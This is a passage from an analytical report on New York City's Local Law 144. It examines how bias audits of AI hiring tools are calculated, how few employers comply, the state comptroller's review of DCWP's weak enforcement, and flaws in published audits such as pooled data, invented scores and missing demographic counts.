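AucDI is the group's average impact ratio across cut-offs. PfDI is the probability that a cut-off chosen according to the weights satisfies the four-fifths rule. Filippi and colleagues weight all cut-offs equally and provisionally treat a result below 0.8 on either measure as unfair.

The paper tests the measures on three invented pairs of groups. In the first pair, both groups have the same average but different spreads, as in the table above. In the second, one group scores in the middle while the other splits into very high and very low scorers. In the third, the lower halves of the two groups match, but one group's high scorers cluster around 80 and the other's around 70. The median method gives a ratio at or close to 1 for all three pairs, while the new measures detect the differences.

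The study also used scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a score of 50 as its cut-off. It compared the ratio at that cut-off with the ratio at the median for each model, once by sex and once by ethnicity. In 4 of the 20 comparisons, one ratio breached the four-fifths rule for some group and the other did not. In three of those four, the breach appeared only at the company's cut-off. The two methods agreed in the other 16, but a score of 50 is in the middle of the scale. The methods could differ much more for an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

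The critique of the median is convincing, but the alternatives also have a weakness when every cut-off counts equally. For the bell curves in the table, PfDI for group B is about 0.67, which correctly indicates a problem. AucDI is about 0.81, which narrowly passes, even though members of group B are only a third as likely as members of group A to be in the top 200. The average is high because it includes all the cut-offs below the median, which this employer would never use and where group B does at least as well as group A.

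Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that realistic weights would greatly improve both measures. If all the weight goes on the employer's actual cut-off, AucDI equals the ordinary impact ratio, 0.33 in this case. Auditors could therefore report the ratio at each employer's cut-off or, if the employer has no fixed cut-off, at several, such as the top 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The rules already allow this, since they set only minimum requirements. Ratios for the top few per cent would be noisier and need confidence intervals.

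### No failing score, and no evidence about the job

DCWP illustrates the scoring calculation with a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the gap. Even with a much larger sample, the employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool. DCWP's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to an audit's results.

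The employer also doesn't have to define culture fit, show that the software measures it, or show that it matters for the job. The employer's notice has to list the characteristics a tool assesses, but nobody has to justify them.

The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that includes, but is "not limited to", testing for disparate impact. DCWP could have tried to require evidence of validity under that wording, though an employer might have argued that such evidence doesn't belong in an audit of bias. The current rules require only the counts, rates and ratios.

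A low ratio can still have legal consequences, because other discrimination laws apply and Local Law 144 preserves any right applicants have to sue. DCWP enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify, and it refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 gives plaintiffs initial evidence for a discrimination claim. That risk is probably the strongest pressure the law puts on employers, and it also gives them a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

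The audit also doesn't measure bias by age or disability, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Even a flawless audit could not have shown whether Workday's software disadvantages applicants over 40.

### Borrowed categories, and the rules in 2026

Those categories come from a federal form, the EEO-1 report. Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 file it each year, reporting how many workers they have by sex, race and ethnicity in each of ten types of job. The reports typically cover more than 50 million employees, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026).

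On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the report. The agency argued that the data are unnecessary to enforce the law and not worth the burden (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, also said that the report may encourage employers to discriminate. Most of the 22 speakers at an August hearing opposed the plan (Savage and Olson 2026, *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection*). When the comment period closed later that month, the EEOC had received nearly 3,000 comments, which Law360 described as sharply divided (*EEOC Plan To End Data Surveys Draws About 3K Comments*).

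New York's law requires testing for any category that employers must include in the report. If the report is abolished, an employer could argue that there are no categories left to test. A court might well reject that argument and read the law as referring to the categories that existed when the council passed it. The council could prevent the argument by listing the groups in the law itself.

DCWP does not appear to have changed its rules in 2026. In late August, its main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2023 rule and guidance. The agency's proposed rules that autumn concerned junk fees and customer-service chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm expects tougher enforcement under DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. DLA Piper's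 *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the agency's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines' section on adverse impact. The city's requirements and the Guidelines have little in common beyond the impact ratio, though an employer could easily conclude that a bias audit satisfies both.

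| | Local Law 144 | Uniform Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Using a covered tool to screen people for a New York City job | Adverse impact from any selection procedure triggers the duty to justify it |
| Measure | Selection or scoring rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these; auditors may pool jobs and employers | Selection rates by sex and by race and ethnicity, job by job |
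| Threshold | None | Four-fifths as a rule of thumb, with allowance for significance and small numbers |
| Validity evidence | None | Usually a criterion-related, content or construct study, if the employer keeps a procedure with adverse impact |
| Independence | The auditor must have no role in the tool and no job with, or financial interest in, the vendor or an employer using it | No independent auditor; the employer or vendor can do the study |
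| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, from an audit less than a year old | Records that federal agencies can inspect, with no public summary |

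## Do employers comply with New York City's law?

Few employers have published a bias audit under Local Law 144. It is hard to tell how many of the others are breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. The best evidence comes from a 2023 search of 391 employers' websites and a later state audit of DCWP's enforcement.

### A search of 391 employers

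For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audit summaries and the notices that tell applicants about the tool. The students began on 24 October 2023, less than four months after enforcement started. After an hour of training, they searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, about as long as a dedicated applicant might spend. They saved anything that looked relevant, and the researchers removed the false matches.

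Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers added the 100 top-ranked providers of internships and the employers they had identified in a pilot search that summer. They then dropped businesses far from New York, which left 511 employers, and drew 391 of these at random.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
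|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law. A missing notice is weak evidence of a violation, because employers may send notices by mail or email and the students did not submit applications.

The 5% figure could be wrong in either direction. The pilot search had found audits from 14 employers. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them on average. Most of the 18 audits may therefore have come from employers already found in the pilot, and the rate among the other employers drawn would then be about 2%.

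However, the students missed some audits. The researchers had Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, email employers to follow up. Of the 26 that replied, two supplied audits the students had not found. If the employers that didn't reply had unseen audits at the same rate, there would be about 28 more. That estimate is probably too high, because employers with an audit to show had more reason to reply.

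Other early counts were low too. About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found published results from five companies. A year later, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies, two of which had since taken down their reports, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). A dataset from 2025 contains 116 audits.

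### What an applicant would have to do

Local Law 144 sets no limit on impact ratios, so its effect depends partly on applicants reading the audits and avoiding employers whose tools do badly. Few applicants could manage this if the Cornell students' experience is typical. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Employers had put the documents in website footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits. Only 31% of the records that students thought might be audit reports actually were.

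Some employers posted confusing documents. One published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that alone does not exempt an employer from the law.

The reports were mostly tables with little explanation. Even an applicant who understood them couldn't compare the tool with the employer's human recruiters, because employers don't have to report how their recruiters treat the same groups. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 might still be fairer than the recruiters it replaced.

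### Nearly every published ratio is above 0.8

Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 different reports. These contained 386 impact ratios, nine of them below 0.8. Wright and colleagues report that 96% were above the threshold, but their counts work out to about 98%.

Some of these ratios could not have been low, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate in the comparison, so the group with the highest rate always has a ratio of 1. The reports also left out 20% of ratios on the ground that the group made up less than 2% of the data, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. One audit, by Holistic AI for the company Lendlease, gave no ratios for race or ethnicity.

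Employers may also be choosing which audits to publish. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer withdrew its report before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

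Selective publishing could make low ratios look rare even if they were common. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 find a ratio below 0.8. If 35 of those 40 don't publish their audits and the other 60 employers do, only five of the 65 published audits, or 8%, contain a low ratio.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their bias audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit could cost far more. They suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing evidence for such a suit. The EEOC has since retreated from disparate impact cases, which reduces the risk, but applicants can still sue.

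The ratios may also be high because the audited tools treated groups similarly, or because pooled data and the median cut-off hid gaps between groups. The published figures can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer's missing document is a violation. The term therefore covers both lawful and unlawful behaviour.

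An employer with no audit on its website might not use an AI hiring tool, which is lawful. It might be using a covered tool in violation of the law because it doesn't know about the law, is waiting for an auditor, or has decided to withhold its audit. It might have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. Or it might have posted the audit somewhere applicants are unlikely to look.

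Because of this uncertainty, the count is consistent with very different compliance rates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted audits. If only those 14 used a covered tool, every employer that needed to publish an audit had done so. If 27% of the 267 used one, 72 should have published audits and about one in five did. If half used one, about one in ten complied. The 27% is the share of organisations in SHRM's 2025 survey that used AI in recruiting. It is only an illustration, because it includes software that doesn't score candidates.

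The employers' replies to the emails reduce the uncertainty only a little. In 23 of the 26 replies, employers said the law did not apply to them. That answer could come from an employer with no AI tool or from one that combines a model's score with two other criteria of equal weight. Another employer said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

Wright and colleagues would remove most of this discretion. They suggest that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also recommend that employers file audits in a standard format in one public repository. These changes would make audits easier to find and compare, but an outsider still wouldn't know whether an employer with no audit on file had a covered tool. The repository would be more informative if employers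 without a covered tool had to file a short statement saying so.

### The state's audit of DCWP

On 2 December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, the city's technology office and its human rights commission. They read DCWP's policies, made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. They also searched EEOC cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for employers and vendors that the law might cover.

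DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but hardly anyone complained. In January 2024 the agency said it had received none, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the state auditors counted two complaints over their review period.

The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants often don't know that software has scored them, and those who do may not know where to complain. DCWP's website had no clear instructions for complaining about a hiring tool. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that 311 often sent callers to other agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city did not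 record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. DCWP's reviewers had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

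The 17 potential violations can't be turned into a compliance rate for New York employers. The 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications that identified employers with published audits, so these companies had at least visibly tried to comply. One company could also account for several violations. The comparison is better evidence about DCWP, which missed nearly all the problems another public body found in the same documents.

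The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. The agency promised clearer instructions for complaints, training for staff and a system to track each case. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, ask the city's technology office for technical advice, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

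DCWP declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had identified, although it might look at some. These refusals limit the value of its promises to handle complaints better, because it receives almost none.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. Its claim about non-compliance carries little weight, since it had mostly looked at employers that had published audits. Its claim about resources is more persuasive. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources to acquire that expertise.

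It is also unclear how much DCWP can do without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the state auditors concluded that DCWP could enforce the law proactively and rarely did.

### DCWP's new leadership in 2026

DCWP has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who took over in January 2026 and previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale reports that the mayor has expanded DCWP's budget and staff, and that the agency has a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities.

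However, no fine or settlement under Local Law 144 appears to have become public in 2026. The new administration first targeted hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers and plans more work on wages. The division could probably also check the numbers in a bias audit, since it can already analyse delivery workers' pay.

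In a speech on AI in late September, Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). On 5 October, Levine spoke at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI. Council members questioned representatives of leading AI companies, and former researchers at those companies warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. The Council was introducing new AI legislation before the hearing, according to Gioino's *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (2026).

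An earlier bill, proposed in May by Council Member Julie Won, responds to weaknesses the state auditors found. It would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to run and publicise an online complaint portal and recommend cases for enforcement. The office could not impose penalties itself. Hoodline counted seven sponsors and reported that the bill had gone to committee. The bill would make complaining easier, but as Hoodline describes it, employers would still decide whether Local Law 144 covers their tools.

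### Why so few audits?

The low numbers have several possible explanations. Some employers may not use AI hiring tools, or may have stopped using them in New York. Others may use tools that the law's narrow definition excludes, or may have used their discretion too liberally in deciding that it excludes theirs. Lawyers may have advised some to keep bad audit results private. Employers may also have concluded from weak enforcement that they could ignore the law.

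The evidence is good enough to conclude that some employers without a published audit have covered tools. If the auditors interviewed for the companion study are right, some employers audited covered tools and withheld the results. Nobody knows how many did so, and auditors would not hear from employers that never sought an audit.

The most common reason is probably that employers believe the law does not apply to them, as 23 of the 26 that replied said. But only 7% of the sample replied, and the replies don't show which employers had no tools and which interpreted the definition in their own favor. Columbia News Service quotes a critic, Schellmann, who thinks many employers avoid the law by claiming some human involvement in hiring. It also reports that some wary employers have backed away from using the tools. The law may therefore have changed how some employers hire even though it led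 to no audits there.

The state auditors showed that enforcement was weak, but not that this was why so few employers published audits. An employer that doesn't use a covered tool would not have to publish an audit even under strict enforcement. If DCWP began fining employers and many more audits then appeared, this would suggest that weak enforcement had mattered, although some employers might publish just to be safe.

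DCWP could measure compliance more directly by asking 200 randomly chosen employers what hiring software they use and how recruiters treat its scores. It could check the answers against records of how often recruiters advanced people with low scores. If every employer answered, DCWP could estimate to within about seven percentage points what share of employers use a covered tool without an audit.

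## How good are the published bias audits?

An applicant can rarely learn from a published bias audit how a tool treats people like her. Many audits lack basic information, and some use invented data. A few of these faults violate New York City's rules, but the rules allow most of the serious ones.

The main evidence comes from Gerchick and colleagues, researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when enforcement began, to early November 2024.

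### How the researchers found the audits

The city has no public list of audits, so the search took hundreds of hours. The researchers went through careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, and sometimes one audit on an auditor's website led them to several more. They also saved copies, because some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They left out one report that disappeared before they had checked its data.

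The researchers ended up with 44 reports from 31 organisations, including employers and vendors. One report can cover several tools or jobs, and counting each tool and job separately gives 116 audits, by 11 auditing firms. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each did about 20% of the reports, and BABL AI did 16%. The researchers put every result into one dataset and checked each entry against the original. Where a published selection rate didn't match the published counts, they kept the auditor's figure and noted the discrepancy.

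Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had an audit in the collection. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report that Gerchick and colleagues cite, but much of that software may not score applicants. The collection is also a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because employers could choose not to publish an audit.

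### Half of the audits contain a low ratio

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with *Null Compliance*, which found only nine such ratios among 386, because a single audit can include many ratios. DCWP's format has 23: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 41% of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

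All the low ratios came from comparisons by race and ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other 59% had no clear pattern.

Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance, and the city's formula makes this more likely. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) quotes an auditor who thought the formula's statistical validity went "out the window", because analysts traditionally choose the groups to compare before they see the data. Under Local Law 144, the comparison group is whichever group turns out to have the highest rate.

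With two groups of 100 applicants who all have a 50% chance of selection, the four-fifths rule gives a false alarm about one time in ten. With seven such groups, comparing the lowest observed selection rate with the highest gives a false alarm roughly two times in three. The 53% figure therefore can't show how many tools really treat groups differently.

### Ratios that should not exist

Under the city's definition, no impact ratio should be above 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had divided by the rate of a different group.

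The choice of comparison group can decide whether an impact ratio is above or below 0.8. Suppose a tool passes 50% of white applicants, 45% of Black applicants and 60% of a third group that makes up 1% of all applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 when the third group is the comparison and 0.90 when white applicants are.

One audit, of a tool used by the data company ZoomInfo, seems to have ignored groups below 2% of the sample when choosing the comparison group. This is a defensible reading of the rules, which let auditors exclude such groups from the calculation. It also avoids comparing every other group with a handful of people. Most of the other cases were DCI's audits of HireVue tools at four employers. DCI described its method of combining the data, which sometimes produced a comparison group that didn't have the highest rate.

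DCI therefore strongly influences the 54% figure. It did only a fifth of the reports, but its work for those four employers produced more than half of the roughly 63 audits with a ratio above 1. The figure is better evidence that auditors disagree on how to interpret the formula than that most of them get it wrong.

For some tools, the ratio also has the opposite meaning. HackerRank, which makes programming tests for employers, has software that detects plagiarism, and being selected by it is bad for the applicant. If such a tool flags 10% of group A and 5% of group B, the formula gives group B a ratio of 0.50, although group A is worse off. Gerchick and colleagues left two HackerRank tools out of their count of low ratios for this reason.

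### The same results at different employers

Some employers published results identical to those of other employers, without explaining why. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates". To count as duplicates, two results had to match on the tool, the group and the exact number of applications, and usually on the impact ratio and the dates of the data.

In 2023, for example, the results that the drug company Pfizer posted for men and women matched the retailer Burlington's at one cut-off. Burlington's were for a tool it used to hire interns and new graduates. The airline JetBlue and the bank Citizens also seem to have drawn on some of the same analyses. All the duplicates were in DCI's audits, and all were for HireVue tools except one in a Wells Fargo report that didn't name the vendor.

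The most likely cause is pooled data, which the rules allow, although the researchers couldn't rule out coincidence or a shared audit. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. An applicant to Pfizer, however, might reasonably assume that the figures on its website describe Pfizer's applicants. A sentence giving each employer's share of the data would solve this.

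Pooling data can hide differences between jobs as well as between employers. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications, which found that a pymetrics tool can pass an audit of its combined results while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers thought the city's guidance appeared to tell auditors to pool data across positions and employers. The rules permit pooling but do not require it, so an auditor could publish separate figures for each job.

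### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The auditor has to leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. In several audits, they far outnumbered the applicants whose race and sex were known.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have had:

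lowest rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Both formulas assume that every unknown applicant belonged to the group. The first assumes that they were all rejected, and the second that they were all selected. Dividing each rate by the top group's rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

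Suppose a tool selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the top group's rate is 0.50. The auditor reports a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants are of unknown group, this group's rate could be as low as 45 ÷ 150, or 0.30, and as high as 95 ÷ 150, or about 0.63. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to about 1.27. (A group with a ratio above 1 would itself have become the top group.)

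The range is much narrower if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones. Suppose the group makes up a fifth of both the known applicants and the 50 unknown ones. Then only ten people are in doubt, and the ratio must be between 0.82 and 1.00, as long as the top group's rate stays at 0.50.

Among audits that gave the number of applicants whose demographic group was unknown, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all those applicants came from the group in question. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

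The 28% figure is more plausible. The 70% figure assumes, for each group in turn, that all applicants of unknown race belong to that group, but the same applicants can't all be Black and also all be Asian. The milder assumption behind the 28% is probably not exactly right either, since some groups may be more reluctant than others to state their race. Gerchick and colleagues consider both assumptions unlikely to hold in practice.

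Both percentages are calculated as if every unknown member of the group were rejected, and both include ratios that were already low, so they don't estimate how many ratios really are below 0.8. The calculation also understates how far a ratio could fall, because it holds the top group's rate fixed. In the example, suppose the top group has 400 known applicants and the other 40 unknown applicants also belong to it. If the tool selected all 40 and rejected the ten from the smaller group, the ratio would fall to 0.75.

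Auditors could narrow the range with almost no extra work by publishing the selection rate of the unknown applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in the example, the widest possible range would shrink from 0.60–1.27 to 0.72–1.12.

### Invented applicants and random scores

Of the 44 reports, 75% used records of real applicants and 16% (seven reports) used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the type of data used in the other 9%.

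At least one auditor made up the scores with a random-number generator. If the auditor drew every score from the same range, about half of each group would score above the median, so all the ratios would be close to 1, apart from chance variation. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, the lower ratio would nearly always be above 0.9. Such an audit tests the random-number generator and would give the same result for any tool.

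BABL AI's 2024 audit of HackerRank's image-analysis tool used test data, and every group had the same selection rate. That result may not be worthless, because the tool might really treat the groups in the test data alike. But it applies to actual applicants only to the extent that the test cases resemble them.

Invented applicants can be useful if the tool actually scores them. For example, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores. The rules don't distinguish this from inventing the scores.

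### What changed in the second year

The law requires a new audit every year. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. The other 12 organisations may still have complied with the law. Some may have stopped using the tool or moved the report, and an audit from December 2023 would not have needed replacing until after the search ended.

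Second reports did not always add new evidence. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the year before, and others mixed old and new data. Almost all used the same auditor and type of data as in 2023. Few readers could tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed, since the reports didn't reliably give a version number.

In 86% of the audits, the researchers also couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, although the rules require employers to publish it. They couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits, and the auditor's name was missing from four audits (3.4%).

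### What auditors say about getting data

Auditors can only analyse the data they receive. Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on audits under the law or knew the field. Not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part. Many interviewees sold auditing or related services, which gave them some reason to blame vendors and favour more auditing, but they also described bad practice in their own trade.

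The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data. Auditors said that vendors worried about trade secrets and that non-disclosure agreements kept auditors from seeing what they needed. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report from the same project, says that auditors routinely call access to data their greatest obstacle.

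One auditor said some clients were "frugal" with data but shared everything once the first results indicated a problem. This introduces a bias, because incomplete data will get a second look if it produces a low ratio but may go unchecked into the report if the ratio is reassuring.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing data. One told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Suppose an employer's ratio for one group was 0.74 in its first year, 0.79 in its second and 0.86 in its third. No rule specifies which period to use, so an auditor could use only the third year and publish the best figure.

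In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also suspect that the data in some published audits didn't come from New York, based on the mix of groups in it. They work for Eticas, which sells auditing software for this law. They would limit audits to data from the previous 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city. This is sensible for a large employer, but a small one might then have too few applicants for a useful result.

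Auditors described some practices that clearly break the rules. They often inferred applicants' race or sex from their names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. If the client also divided the successful applicants evenly, the ratio of men's and women's selection rates would be 1 no matter what the tool did.

### Who counts as independent?

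Under the rules, an auditor can't work for the employer or vendor or have helped develop the tool, but the company being audited can choose and pay its auditor. Cen and Alur call such auditors "external" and reserve "third-party" for those the audited organisation hasn't hired, such as regulators or journalists.

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what an auditor may do besides auditing. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried out the audit, some also advised on reducing bias, and some certified other people's audits. Two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the clients they audit. Two firms rejected the title of auditor because they gave advice, which they also found more lucrative than a yearly audit. Others saw no conflict, and one said that working closely with clients on their data led to better audits.

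That argument has some merit, since an auditor can't do much with bad records. But an auditor who has advised a client on reducing bias is then judging the results of that advice. Some early audits were plainly not independent. Employers did them in-house, reasoning that another department of the same company was independent enough.

No official body licenses these auditors or routinely checks their work. Timko and Schmidt don't say whose audits were involved in the 17 potential violations the state's review found, and they wrote their summary for the blog of DCI, which is one of the main auditors.

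Auditors and vendors have also made claims that their data can't support. BABL AI stated that a matching tool from Eightfold, a recruitment software company, had "passed" various standards, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by BABL AI with a "failed" verdict, perhaps partly because a client is unlikely to publish one. A dashboard for another company's tool used only test data and marked every result green. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group.

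Some practitioners want audits to cover more than ratios. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by people who conduct audits under the law, calls a purely mathematical view of bias insufficient. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for this law, agree. They also write that the law relies on an "80/20 rule", but this is wrong because the law sets no threshold.

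### Two audits from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for audits from 2025 and 2026, but two recent reports have some of the same problems.

BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (29 June 2026) covers Eightfold's AI interviewer. The table comparing men and women uses records of real candidates, who reported their own gender. The tables for race and for combinations of race and sex use synthetic data, so their ratios don't describe people who took the interview.

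The accounting firm PwC (2026) published an audit in which every ratio was above 0.8. The lowest was 0.81, for Asian applicants:

| | Applications | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24,464 | 86.2% | 13.8% |
| Asian | 41,715 | 70.3% | 29.7% |

Asian applicants were more than twice as likely as white applicants to be rejected. With this many applicants, chance can't explain the gap. The ratio of their pass rates is still above 0.8 because most people in both groups passed. There may be a good job-related reason for the difference, but PwC doesn't have to give one.

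PwC started with 95,715 records and removed incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review. It also excluded people of unknown race or sex, but its summary omits their number, which the rules require. The published counts imply that between 3,668 and 12,357 applications were missing from the comparison by race, depending on how many PwC had already removed for other reasons. Suppose half of them came from Asian applicants, as in the known data. The Asian ratio would then fall below 0.8 if the pass rate for those applications was under about 40% (with 3,668 missing) or about 60% (with 12,357 missing).

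PwC had not yet deployed the tool, but it calls the records "historic data". Under the rules, "historical data" means records of a tool's actual use, so these are test data. It is also unclear from the summary whether the results came from the new tool or from an earlier screening process. If they came from the earlier process, the ratios are not evidence about the tool. PwC doesn't name its auditor, and it reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its tool.

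### Broken rules and missing rules

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems to breaches of the rules. The table sorts the main ones.

| Practice | Under the city's rules |
|---|---|
| Not publishing the date of first use | Breach by the employer |
| Not publishing the number of applicants of unknown race or sex | Breach by the employer |
| Guessing applicants' race or sex | Breach by the auditor |
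| Using another department of the same company as auditor | Breach by the employer |
| Comparing groups with one that doesn't have the highest rate | Contrary to the definition, unless the 2% exclusion covers it |
| Advising a client and then auditing it | Not clearly covered |
| Using random scores as test data | No standard for test data |
| Using the same data two years running | No rule on the age of data |
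| Taking nearly all the data from other employers | Allowed |

Stricter enforcement would fix the first four, and DCWP could find the first two by reading the published summaries. The last three do more to make the published ratios differ from what happens to an employer's own applicants, and an auditor can do all three without breaking a rule. DCWP wrote most of the relevant rules, so it could probably set a time period for the data and a standard for test data without a new law.

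A rule about summaries would not reveal whether an employer had supplied honest data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators choose a small share of audited systems at random and run them alongside the developer and the auditor. Cen and Alur would let every auditor at least submit test cases to a tool and see its output. The random checks would need expertise that DCWP says it lacks, but only for a few tools a year. Any employer tempted to select data that improved its results would have to consider the chance of being picked.

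## What do experiments on hiring models find that the audits miss?

A bias audit compares real applicants, who differ in many ways besides their race and sex. In an experiment, researchers can change one detail of an application and keep the rest the same, and they have tested dozens of language models this way. Most of the effects they found are either too small to breach the four-fifths rule or involve something that New York's audits don't measure.

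### Matched applications

In a correspondence experiment, researchers submit applications that differ only in a signal of race, sex, age or disability, often the applicant's name. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two well-known examples. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

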